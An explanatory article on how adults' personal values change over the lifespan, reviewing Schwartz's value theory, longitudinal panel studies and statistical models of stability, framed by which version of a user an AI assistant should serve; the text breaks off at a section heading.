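# How Adult Values Change Over Time, and Whose Preferences an AI Should Serve: the Past, Present or Future Self's

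## What it means for an adult's values to change, and how psychologists measure it

Psychologists define values as abstract goals, such as security, pleasure or helping others, that a person treats as guides across many situations. An adult's values can change over the years, which creates a problem for anyone who builds an AI system to act on her behalf. Suppose Nora starts using an AI assistant at 28 to look for jobs, handle her savings and plan her holidays. It learns from her instructions and choices that she cares a lot about novelty and little about a safe income, so it sends her short contracts abroad and puts almost nothing into her pension. When she is 40, the assistant will still send her short contracts if it acts on what it learnt twelve years earlier, but it will send her permanent posts near home if it has followed her recent choices.

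The assistant could serve Nora as she was at 28, as she is at 40, or as she will be at 60, and these selves might not approve of each other. At 28 she might have dreaded becoming someone who reads mortgage offers. At 40 she might be glad she changed, or she might blame the change on a bad decade and wish she were still as willing to take risks. Psychologists can use surveys to measure how much people like Nora change, but not to decide which Nora the assistant should serve, because that is a moral question.

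An AI system is aligned to a person's present preferences if it is built to choose, from the options open to it, the one she would rank highest now. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) states and then criticises the usual formula for a single user, that the system should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. The formula doesn't specify what the system should do once those preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that common training methods treat preferences as fixed.

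### Values, preferences, attitudes and traits

A preference is a ranking of particular options, and it depends on beliefs, mood and circumstances as well as values. At 40, Nora may turn down a contract in Lisbon because security has come to matter more to her, which is a change in values. But if she turns it down because her father is ill and looking after family has always been important to her, only her ranking of the job offers has changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts what people want into four layers, from lowest to highest: momentary urges, practical goals, commitments of identity and abstract values. An assistant that learns from clicks and purchases will mostly pick up the lower layers, so it could easily mistake a month of tiredness for a change in values.

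Researchers on AI alignment often blur this distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on "value alignment" and finds that 79% never define or describe values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. It also classes 53% of the papers as treating values as static, but that figure is uncertain because annotators agreed on the item only 51% of the time.

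Attitudes are judgements of specific things, such as a policy, a party or a neighbour. Inferring values from them is risky, as *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) illustrates with a four-item scale by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. The scale sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by the goals they choose for their country, one of which is fighting rising prices. When researchers replaced that goal with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists than the prices item when unemployment was high, and fewer when inflation was high. A long-running study built on such questions would partly measure changes in unemployment and inflation.

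Personality traits are more closely related to values. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) uses kindness to show the difference. Kindness is a trait in someone who tends to behave kindly and a value in someone for whom being kind is an important motive. The two often go together, but values relate more strongly than traits to religiosity and voting, while traits relate more strongly to well-being. These findings count against the view, held by some psychologists, that values are little more than surface expressions of traits.

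### Ten values on a circle

Most current research on value change uses a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Basic Human Values*, his overview of the theory, derives ten values from three needs that he takes to be universal: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the need of groups to survive. Everyone holds all ten values to some degree, but people rank them differently.

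| Part of the circle | Value | What the person is after |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
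| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking their expectations |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The good of the people one is close to |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The good of all people and of nature |

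The values form a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the list, is next to self-direction, at the top. Neighbouring values are compatible. Tradition and conformity, for example, both involve giving way to outside expectations. Values on opposite sides conflict. Someone intent on novelty will tend to undermine old customs, and someone intent on her own success will often get in the way of people who need her help. The theory therefore sets openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) notes that a person can still pursue both sides of an opposition, but in different acts and at different times. The circular structure implies a pattern of change in which, if security becomes more important to Nora, stimulation should become less important.

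Schwartz reports evidence for the circle from samples in 67 countries. He concedes that no test could settle whether the ten values cover everything. But when researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the list had missed, the new items fit within the existing ten values.

He devised two main kinds of questionnaire. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares them. The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) lists 57 abstract terms, such as social justice or wealth, each with a short gloss. The respondent first picks her most and least important values, then rates each term as a guiding principle in her life, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is easier for people who do not think in abstractions. It describes a series of people and asks how much each is like the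 respondent. One portrait for achievement reads: "Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people." The respondent ticks one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and researchers score the answers from 1 to 6, with higher scores for greater importance. The 21-item version in the European Social Survey takes most people between two and five minutes.

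Schwartz argues that people don't just tick whatever sounds admirable, because their scores go along with their conduct. For example, Israeli economics students averaged 3.54 on power and humanities students 2.66, although the groups were small (47 and 36 people).

A second correction matters more for measuring change. Some respondents call nearly everything important, and others stick to the middle of the scale. GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences, therefore recommends subtracting each person's average across all items from each of her value scores. Someone who averages 5 overall and scores 5.5 on security gets +0.5. Someone who averages 3.5 and scores 4.5 gets +1.0, so security is a higher priority for her, despite her lower raw score. But these centred scores can show only changes in priorities, so if all ten values came to matter more to Nora by the same amount, her centred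 scores would not change.

### Growing older, or born earlier?

In an Italian sample of 5,867 people, Schwartz found that older respondents rated hedonism lower (a correlation with age of −.35) and tradition higher (.26). These figures don't by themselves show how Nora's values will change as she ages, because the survey was cross-sectional, meaning it questioned people of different ages once. In a survey taken in 2020, for example, the respondents aged 28 were born around 1992 and those aged 68 around 1952. Age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth, and the year of the survey is the same for everyone, so age and birth year carry exactly the same information, and no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

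Older and younger adults could differ in their values because they were born at different times or because people change as they age. Inglehart argues that people form their values in adolescence and change little afterwards, so those who grew up amid poverty and danger still value security in a comfortable old age. This is a cohort effect, a difference that comes from when people were born. Ageing could produce the same pattern. As strength and memory decline, novelty becomes more threatening and a predictable life more attractive, and well before that, a job and children give people something to protect. Schwartz finds that these accounts mostly predict the same correlations. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) notes that political scientists have tended to attribute age differences in values to generation, while others attribute the same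 differences to development.

A panel study questions the same people again at intervals of months or years, so their birth year stays constant. If people born in 1992 rate stimulation lower at 40 than they did at 28, their birth year cannot be the reason. This is why *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch adults of all ages for twelve years.

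Panels have weaknesses too. Everyone in them lives through the same recessions and pandemics while growing older, so what looks like an effect of age may be an effect of those events. Comparing people who reach 40 in different years helps, but because age is calendar year minus birth year, no design can separate steady trends in all three without a further assumption. People also drop out, and those whose lives and values are changing most may be the most likely to do so. In the study by Lake and colleagues, 7,453 Australians answered the values questions in the first wave, and 2,875 of them answered again in the third, two years after the first. Those who stayed were older and had initially valued security more and stimulation less than those who left.

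### Three senses of "stable"

Researchers with panel data report stability in several senses, and the same study can find perfect stability in one sense and large change in another. For example, Nora and two friends of the same age might be scored from 1 to 6 on three values at 28 and again at 40. Each person's scores add up to 12 both times, so centring them on that person's average would not change any comparison.

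| | Stimulation | Security | Benevolence | Own order at 28 | Own order at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 5 → 3 | 3 → 5 | 4 → 4 | stimulation, benevolence, security | security, benevolence, stimulation |
| Karl | 6 → 4 | 1 → 3 | 5 → 5 | stimulation, benevolence, security | benevolence, stimulation, security |
| Mei | 4 → 2 | 2 → 4 | 6 → 6 | benevolence, stimulation, security | benevolence, security, stimulation |
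| Group average | 5 → 3 | 2 → 4 | 5 → 5 | | |

*Rank-order stability* is the correlation between people's scores on a value at two times. It shows whether they keep their positions relative to one another. Here it is 1.0 for all three values. For example, Karl scores highest on stimulation at both ages, followed by Nora and then Mei.

*Mean-level change* is the rise or fall of the group's average. Average stimulation has dropped by two points and average security has risen by two, which are large changes on a six-point scale. Rank-order stability does not capture these changes because everybody moved together. The rank order can also change while the average stays the same. If Karl and Mei had swapped their stimulation scores and Nora's had stayed the same, the average would have remained at 5 and the rank-order correlation would have been −1.

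*Profile stability* is the degree to which one person's own ordering of values stays the same over time. Researchers can compute it as a rank correlation across that person's values. It is .5 for Karl and Mei, and −1 for Nora, whose order has completely reversed.

Profile stability is the most relevant of these measures for an assistant with one user. A study of these three people could correctly report perfect rank-order stability. But if a designer took that to mean that values learnt when a user was 28 were safe to use at 40, the assistant would serve Nora very badly.

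### Measurement error

Every one of these figures comes from questionnaires, and part of any questionnaire score is noise. People misread an item, answer in a hurry or hesitate between two boxes. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between people that reflects real differences rather than error; at a reliability of .70, 30% of the variation is noise. Noise makes values look less stable than they are. When both measurements are equally reliable,

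**observed correlation = true correlation × reliability.**

The reason is clearest if each score is treated as a true score plus a random error that is unrelated to the true score and to the error on the other occasion. On average, such errors don't change the covariance between the two occasions, which is the extent to which high scores at one time go with high scores at the other. But they make the scores more spread out each time, so the observed standard deviation is the true one divided by the square root of the reliability. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the reliability. If the true correlation over twelve years is .80 and the reliability is .70, researchers will observe a correlation of .56. With the same reliability, they will observe only .70 even if nobody's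 position has changed.

Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability gives an estimate of true stability, but choosing which reliability to use is difficult. One way to measure reliability is to give people the same questionnaire twice, before their values have had time to change. Schwartz reports that when students filled in the PVQ twice, the correlations for the ten values ranged from .66 to .88 over two weeks in Israel and from .62 to .82 over six weeks in Germany. Another measure, Cronbach's alpha, shows how well the items for one value agree on a single occasion. It gives lower figures, averaging .57 for the 21-item version, according to Schwartz, and .77 for a newer 57-item one.

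The choice of reliability estimate makes a large difference. An observed correlation of .45 becomes .79 when divided by the alpha of .57, but .60 when divided by the retest figure of .75. Alpha probably corrects too much. Schwartz picked items to cover different sides of a value (power includes both wealth and authority), so a person's answers to them vary for reasons other than noise. Retest figures may correct too little, since students who remember their answers from two weeks earlier will look more consistent than they are.

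Random errors affect group averages much less, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out over a thousand respondents, but they can make a single person's scores misleading. Suppose that scores on security have a standard deviation of one point and a reliability of .70. The typical error is then about 0.55 points on one score and about 0.77 on the difference between two scores. Even if security mattered exactly as much to Nora at 40 as at 28, her two scores would differ by more than 0.77 points about one time in three.

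## How much values change between early adulthood and old age

Over about a decade, most adults keep roughly the same rank among other people on each value, and group averages move by a fraction of a point on the questionnaire. Values change fastest in people's twenties and early thirties, and some hardly change at any age. The main evidence comes from the Netherlands and Germany, where researchers have surveyed the same people about their values for more than ten years.

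### Twelve years in the Netherlands

Leijen and colleagues used data from seven rounds of a Dutch internet panel, from 2008 to 2020. In each round, respondents rated goals such as "an exciting life" and "national security" on a seven-point scale. The goals come from a survey by the psychologist Milton Rokeach that preceded Schwartz's. The researchers sorted them into nine of Schwartz's ten values, leaving out tradition, and subtracted each person's average rating from their scores.

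| Generation | People | Mean age in 2008 | Profile stability | Rank-order correlation | Change in stimulation | Change in security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials (born 1980–92) | 106 | 21 | .48 | .34 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Generation X (1965–79) | 343 | 37 | .56 | .43 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Baby-boomers (1946–64) | 865 | 54 | .64 | .47 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Silent generation (1925–45) | 285 | 68 | .62 | .40 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

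The stability figures compare 2008 with 2020. Profile stability is averaged over people, and rank-order stability is averaged over the nine values. The last two columns give the change over twelve years, in points on the seven-point scale, calculated from the growth curves the researchers fitted.

Profile stability averaged .61 across the whole sample. If someone's most important value swapped places with her sixth most important and the other seven stayed where they were, her profile stability would be .58, so the average respondent's order changed by about that much. Individual results varied widely. Half of the respondents scored above .70, a quarter scored below .47, and one person's order almost completely reversed (−.97). The average overstates how far people keep to an order of their own, because most Dutch people rank benevolence near the top and stimulation near the bottom, so two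 strangers' orders would also tend to correlate.

Average values changed most among Millennials, who came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. The two middle generations changed in mostly the same directions but more slowly. Hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change significantly in any generation.

These 1,599 people are the 24% of the original respondents who answered in all seven rounds. They were older than the full panel in 2008 (50 on average, compared with 46) and slightly better educated. If those who dropped out were changing faster, these figures underestimate how much the population changed.

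### How much of the reshuffling is real

Between neighbouring rounds, which were one to three years apart, the rank-order correlation averaged .53. Between the first round and the last it was .44. The second figure looks low, but the first can't be much higher than the reliability of the questionnaire, so most of the apparent instability was already there after a year or two. If people's true positions did not change between neighbouring rounds, .53 is the reliability, and dividing by it gives the true correlation over twelve years:

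**.44 / .53 ≈ .83**

A correlation is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into the share of pairs of people who swap order. Suppose Nora rates security higher than Karl does in 2008. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and are jointly normal, the chance that she rates it lower than he does in 2020 is

**share of pairs that swap = arccos(r) / π**

with the angle in radians. The share is 0 when r is 1, and one half when r is 0. For the raw correlation of .44 it is 35%. For the corrected .83 it is 19%, so nearly half of the swaps in the raw data would come from noise.

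The correction depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that nobody's true position changes within one to three years. The observed correlations give this some support, since they were about .54 over one year and .53 over three. But slow, steady drift would also fit these numbers. If the true correlation shrinks by just under 2% a year, the observed one should be .54 after one year, .52 after three and .44 after twelve, very close to what the Dutch researchers observed. The true correlation over twelve years would then be about .80, and 21% of pairs would swap.

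The correction also assumes that reliability is the same in every round and that errors in one round are unrelated to errors in another. If someone misunderstands an item the same way every time, the repeated error looks like stability, so .83 may be too high for this reason as well.

Correcting with Cronbach's alpha gives a lower estimate. Alpha averaged .69 for the seven values that Leijen and colleagues measured with more than one item, and dividing by this figure gives a true correlation of about .64, with 28% of pairs swapping. The gap between the two estimates comes largely from temporary states. If Nora answers during a frightening month, she may rate all the security items higher. This rise counts as a real difference under alpha, because the items agree with one another, but as noise under the correction based on neighbouring rounds, because it has gone by the next round. The higher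 estimate is therefore the better guide to lasting change, although estimating lasting change properly requires models that separate it from fluctuation.

These figures don't apply equally to all ages. If the reliability of .53 also held for the Millennials, their raw correlation of .34 would imply a true correlation of about .64, well below the figure for the whole sample. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 106 people.

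### Why other studies report different correlations

The Dutch correlations are lower than some others. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire to 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart. The rank-order correlations averaged .69 over the first interval and .77 over the second.

| Study | People | Interval | Rank-order correlation |
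|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270, aged 20–28 | 4 years | .69, then .77 |
| Lake and colleagues | 2,875 Australians, aged 18–75 | 2 years | .55 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16–84 | 1–3 years | .53 |
| Leijen and colleagues | the same people | 12 years | .44 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | German peace activists, aged about 28–46 | 3½ years | .48 to .69 |
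| Smallenbroek and colleagues | German general population, aged about 21–46 | 2–9 years | .32 to .72 |

People in their twenties look more stable over four years than Dutch adults of all ages do over one. The difference in interval cannot explain this, and neither can age, because the youngest people in the Dutch panel were the least stable. The most likely explanation is that the questionnaires differ in reliability.

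One reason is the number of items in each measure. When a researcher averages several equally good items, their random errors partly cancel out. If one item has reliability r, the average of k such items has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The Dutch measure of power was a single item, "social recognition", which correlated .47 between neighbouring rounds. If that correlation is treated as the item's reliability, the average of three items of the same quality would have a reliability of .73. But stimulation, also a single item, was exactly as stable between neighbouring rounds as benevolence, which had five (.58 for both), so the number of items is not the only factor. People may find it easier to say consistently whether they want an exciting life than whether they want social recognition.

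The effects of age and of the time between surveys are easier to see within a single panel, where the questions stay the same. In the German general population, people's scores for conservation values at ages 21 and 23 correlated at .46, while their scores at 42 and 46 correlated at .72, even though the second interval was twice as long. For self-transcendence, the correlation was .56 over three years in the mid-twenties, fell to .32 over the following nine years, and rose to .49 over the next four.

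Differences in method also complicate the comparison between values and personality traits. Lake and colleagues showed Australians 21 sets of five values and asked them to pick the most and least important in each. Over two years, people's scores on 20 narrowly defined values had an average correlation of .55, compared with .75 for 15 personality traits such as sociability and anxiety. The study used one item for each value and four for each trait, so part of this gap is probably due to a difference in reliability. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, which used other value scales, found that values were nearly as stable as traits over three years.

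Lake and colleagues also found that the values people considered more important were more stable. They used quantile correlations, which estimate how closely two sets of scores are related at a given point in the distribution. Around the 80th percentile of importance, the correlations for values averaged .77, slightly higher than those for traits at the same percentile (.74). For power over resources, the correlation was .92 at the 80th percentile and only .25 at the 20th. If this is right, an assistant has better reason to rely on what Nora cares about most than on how she ranks her lesser concerns.

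The scoring may exaggerate the pattern, though. Scores run from 0.25 to 4, and a value that someone picks as most important as often as least important scores 1. The scale therefore spreads out the scores of important values and compresses those of unimportant ones, which alone tends to raise the correlations at high levels of importance. Benevolence and security, the most popular values in the sample, did not show the pattern clearly. Lake and colleagues partly address the concern about scoring with data from an ordinary rating scale, on which neighbouring values were also more strongly correlated at high levels of importance.

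In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 adults in New Zealand aged 25 to 75 for three years and described their value priorities as highly stable. It is less clear how the averages changed. Leijen and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a rise in self-transcendence and conservation. But in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) write that older participants rated these values higher than younger ones did, while participants' average ratings of all four groups of values fell over the three years. The ratings were not centred on each person's own average, so participants may just have used the scale more cautiously the second time.

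### From 21 to 45 in Germany

The German data cover a longer stretch of life. Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed two panels of people born between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s. In one, researchers measured the values of 242 peace activists and sympathisers six times between 1999 and 2017. Most had a degree, and the panel grew out of a survey that teachers and campaigners handed out to young people in 1985, so it does not represent Germans in general. The other panel, which is representative, provided 19,566 sets of answers from 7,833 people between 1990 and 2016, as their average age rose from 21 to 45.

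For the general population, the researchers estimated these averages at the start and the end, on a four-point scale:

| | Without tertiary education | With tertiary education |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 3.11 → 3.47 | 3.16 → 3.56 |
| Self-transcendence | 2.60 → 2.75 | 2.75 → 2.90 |
| Openness to change | 3.00 → 2.57 | 3.16 → 2.73 |
| Self-enhancement | 3.21 → 2.86 | 3.12 → 2.89 |

All four groups of values changed, mostly between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, and the averages levelled out in the forties. People with tertiary education rated openness and self-transcendence about 0.15 points higher throughout than people without it. At 21 they rated self-enhancement slightly lower, but their rating declined later, and by 2016 the difference had disappeared. The two groups began with nearly the same rating for conservation, but the better educated ended slightly higher, which is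 the reverse of what surveys taken at one time usually find. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that longer study delays work, partnership and children, and that this delays the changes in values.

The activists' values changed in similar directions. On a nine-point scale, conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 between the ages of 28 and 46, self-transcendence rose by 0.2 points and self-enhancement fell by 0.2. Openness to change fell by about 0.2 points in their thirties and then fully recovered, whereas in the general population it fell and did not recover.

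The survey of the general population didn't use Schwartz's questions, so the researchers assigned the available items to his categories after comparing three questionnaires in a separate sample of 1,027 people. In that survey, "conservation" consists of two items, having a happy partnership and having children. Unsurprisingly, 45-year-olds rate these as more important than 21-year-olds do, but this doesn't show that they have become more attached to tradition or public order. The activists' questionnaire included items on social order, politeness and respect for tradition, so the activists' rise in conservation is better evidence of a general shift, although they are a small and unusual group.

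The 26-year curves also combine answers from partly different people. Only 22% of the general sample gave answers spanning the whole period, and most of the others took part either before 2009 or from 2010 onwards.

### Opposite movements within one category

Averages for broad categories can hide opposing changes within them. The Dutch Millennials' scores on self-direction rose by about 0.2 points over twelve years, while their scores on stimulation fell by 0.6. A researcher who had measured only openness to change, the broad category that includes both, would have seen a moderate decline and missed that they had come to care more about thinking for themselves.

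Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, tested how well they could predict people's ages from their values. They used answers from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who had taken an online *TIME* magazine quiz that matched them with Star Wars characters. The quiz asked 20 questions about values, two for each of Schwartz's ten. The four broad categories accounted for about 4% of the variation in age, the ten values for 10% and the 20 separate answers for 12%. The researchers also checked the predictions on people whose answers they had not used to build the models, so the improvement does not come merely from fitting more numbers to the same data.

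The finer levels predicted age better partly because some parts of the same broader value had opposite relationships with age. Within self-enhancement, older people tended to value power more than younger people did, and achievement less. Within conformity, they tended to value respect more and behaving properly less. Within benevolence, they tended to value attention to the needs of others more and helping people less.

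These patterns come from regressions that hold the other answers constant, so they don't always match the simple averages by age. Self-transcendence as a whole rose slightly with age in the averages but was associated with being younger in the regression. When Gvirtz and colleagues plotted the answers to each question by age, the lines did diverge within achievement, conformity and tradition. Still, the data are cross-sectional, the average participant was 27, and two questions give only a rough measure of any value. Answers to the two security questions were barely related (alpha was .29).

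A pattern across 80,000 people also reveals little about any one of them. Given two random participants and all their answers, the models picked the older one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They reached 70% only when the two participants' ages differed by more than 20 years.

*Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, a recent paper by Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, surveyed 465 high-school students on 19 narrower values four times between the ages of 15 and 18. The average scores for dominance over others and for protecting nature both rose, although these values lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. These averages are also hard to interpret. They need not contradict the theory, because some students may have moved towards dominance and others towards nature.

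### Do values settle in early adulthood?

Inglehart's view that values settle in adolescence, known as the formative-years hypothesis, does not fit the panels in its strict form. The Germans changed most in the decade after their mid-twenties, when their values should already have settled. They also belonged to Generation X, so the large changes among young Dutch Millennials were probably due to their age rather than to anything peculiar to people born after 1980.

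Smallenbroek and Stanciu tested the hypothesis on the same Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues used. They left out everyone under 25, stopped in 2019 to avoid the pandemic, and included people who had answered only some of the rounds, which gave them 10,860 respondents. On average, the importance a person placed on universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year. Stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015, and hedonism rose by 0.008. Conformity, benevolence and self-direction showed no significant change on average.

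These changes are slow. Over ten years, someone who started at the median for universalism would reach about the 58th percentile of the original distribution. Most of the changes depended on age. Stimulation and achievement fell among younger adults and levelled off among older ones, while benevolence and conformity rose among younger adults and fell among older ones. Universalism rose at all ages, which is the clearest evidence in this study against the idea that values are fixed after 25.

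Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that about half of the variation in scores lay within persons, and the German study reports similar figures. This variation includes careless answers and the effects of bad weeks, so it doesn't show that half of what people value changes in adulthood. Differences between people's steady trends explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in the Dutch data and 5% to 10% in the German general population.

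The two Dutch teams mostly agree on which values changed, but they analysed the same panel, so this is not an independent replication. They also sorted its items differently. Leijen and colleagues counted "freedom" as self-direction and "wisdom" as universalism, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu did the opposite. That may be why only Leijen's team found that self-direction rose among younger people. Members of both teams have since developed a common scoring in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight values, four of which are measured with only one or two items.

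The two teams disagree more seriously about why older and younger people differ. Leijen and colleagues conclude that the differences are mainly generational, with some change as people age, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most of them to age. They disagree largely because they used different models. Leijen and colleagues compared four generations and measured age only within each one, so any difference between a typical 21-year-old and a typical 54-year-old counted as generational. Smallenbroek and Stanciu let age vary across the whole sample and also included ten birth cohorts, so generation could explain much less of the difference.

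People's scores for stimulation changed fast enough over the twelve years to account for the gaps between generations. In 2008 the Millennials scored −0.38 at an average age of 21, and Generation X scored −0.79 at 37. The Millennials then fell by 0.6 points, which would put them at about −1.0 at 33, below where Generation X had been at 37. The result for security is similar. Ageing alone could therefore explain these gaps, unless events in those years affected the young much more than the old.

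Hedonism is different, because no generation's score changed significantly in the twelve years after 2008, when the Millennials scored 0.60 and the Silent generation 0.08. Smallenbroek and Stanciu otherwise found few differences between cohorts, but they did find that people born earlier valued hedonism less. They also found that hedonism rose slightly as people aged. Schwartz's finding that older Italians care less about pleasure may therefore reflect when they were born. Inglehart's account fits hedonism much better than it fits stimulation or security.

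The evidence is least certain for old age. Both measures of stability were lower in the Silent generation than among the Baby-boomers, although the difference in profile stability was not statistically significant. In New Zealand, the stability of women's conservation values peaked at 50 and then declined. Leijen and colleagues suggest that people may rethink their priorities as death approaches, but also that cognitive decline may make some respondents' answers less reliable. None of these panels has followed the same people from early adulthood into old age. The longest covers 26 years and ends when its members are about 45, so any account of how one person's values change over a whole adult life has to combine data from people born decades apart.

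## Telling lasting change from passing fluctuation

Suppose Nora rates the importance of security at 2 in one survey and at 4 in another two years later. Security may have come to matter more to her permanently, or she may have answered the second survey during a frightening month. Researchers can't tell which from two answers. A lasting change would also affect her later answers, so they need at least three answers from the same person and a model of how each answer depends on the earlier ones.

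### Three models of how answers change

Sociologists have proposed three such models. They apply them to "personal culture", a term that covers a person's attitudes, beliefs, values and habits. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, set out two of them as equations. In the *active updating* model, each answer starts from the last one:

**y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)**

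Here y(t) is a person's answer at time t, and v(t) is the effect of whatever has happened to her since the previous survey. Her answer has no tendency to return to its earlier level, so a change lasts until something else changes her answer.

In the *settled dispositions* model, each answer scatters around a baseline, U, that the person acquired before the study began:

**y(t) = U + v(t)**

Events can still push an answer up or down, but the effect doesn't carry over to the next answer. The model fits even someone with no view who answers at random, because her answers scatter widely around an average that stays the same.

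Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, proposed the *life course adaptation* model, which gives each person a baseline, a, and a yearly slope, b:

**y(t) = a + b × t + e(t)**

The last term, e(t), is fluctuation. The slope may be positive for one person, negative for another and close to zero for a third. If everyone's slope is zero, the model reduces to settled dispositions.

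These models give different forecasts for Nora, who answered 2 and then 4. Active updating predicts another 4, because her latest answer already reflects all earlier changes. Settled dispositions predicts 3, the average of her answers, because both are equally good evidence of a baseline that hasn't moved. Life course adaptation gives no firm forecast, because two answers can't show how much of the rise is a steady trend and how much is fluctuation. A straight line through them would reach 6 at the next survey. Researchers therefore fit this model to everyone's answers together, which pulls an extreme slope like Nora's towards the average slope.

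Kiley and Vaisey combined active updating and settled dispositions in one equation for the third answer:

**expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]**

The parameter φ (phi) is the share of the predictive weight that goes to the more recent answer. If α is 0 and β is 1, the forecast for Nora is 2 + 2φ, which is 3 when φ is .5 and 4 when φ is 1. A φ of .5 points to settled dispositions, and a φ near 1 to active updating. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third one, and would be 0 if everyone answered at random.

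### Four years of answers from American adults

Kiley and Vaisey estimated φ for 183 items from the General Social Survey, using three panels of American adults who were each interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. Most of the items concern attitudes and behaviour, such as views on abortion, trust in institutions and churchgoing. Only a few come close to measuring values, such as whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves.

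For 75 of the 183 items, a model with φ fixed at .5 did better than one that estimated φ freely. The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Most estimates of φ across the 183 items were between .5 and .6, so an answer from two years earlier was usually only a slightly better guide than one from four years earlier.

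One item asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes had been fluctuations, about half of the 257 would have kept their new answer in the third survey and half would have gone back to their old one. 147 kept the new answer, 18 more than expected, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that less than 1% of the sample showed lasting change. That count is probably too low. If L people had changed for good and the rest were equally likely to keep the new answer or go back, L + (257 − L)/2 people would have kept it. Setting this equal to 147 gives L = 37, or 1.6% of the sample, which is about twice the published figure but still a small minority.

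Some items showed much more lasting change. For confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government, φ was .95 in the panel that began in 2008 and .57 in the next panel, which fell entirely within Barack Obama's presidency. The figure was higher in the 2008 panel because a new president took office between its first and second surveys. The question then referred to a different administration, so the lasting change in people's answers is weak evidence of a change in their values. Party affiliation and gun ownership also showed lasting change. So did answers on gay rights, at a time when leading politicians were changing their own positions on the issue.

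Age made a consistent difference to 22 of the 108 items that showed some updating. On most of these, people aged 30 or under updated more. People over 30 showed no evidence of updating on whether they considered themselves liberal or conservative. Eight items showed the opposite pattern, including one on whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few people have to think about when young.

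A φ close to .5 is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because fluctuation pulls φ towards .5 even when all real change lasts. Suppose that people's true positions have variance s, that fluctuation adds variance f to every answer, and that lasting change adds variance d between one survey and the next. If these three sources of variation are unrelated, regressing the third answer on the other two gives

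**φ = [sf + d(s + f)] / [2sf + d(s + f)]**

With no fluctuation, φ is 1. With s = 0.70, f = 0.30 and d = 0.01, φ is .51, which is very hard to distinguish from .5. A φ of .55 would require a d of about 0.047 every two years. If changes of that size accumulated, the typical person would move by nearly half a standard deviation in ten years. So most of the change between two surveys can be noise even while substantial real change builds up over a decade.

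Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed the same 183 items with structural equation models, which are fitted to the means, variances and covariances of all three answers. The earlier method predicted only the third answer, so it drew almost no information from people who gave the same answer twice and then changed. They also kept the three panels separate, which produced 536 data sets. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and active updating in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Among items that appeared in all three panels, settled dispositions fitted better every time for 69, and active updating did so for only three: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. Gun ownership is a useful check on the method, because a gun someone buys stays in the house until she gets rid of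 it.

This result supports the earlier one less than one from a new sample would, because both come from the same data. The BIC also favours the simpler model when the evidence is weak, so a panel of only four years can miss slow change.

### Longer panels

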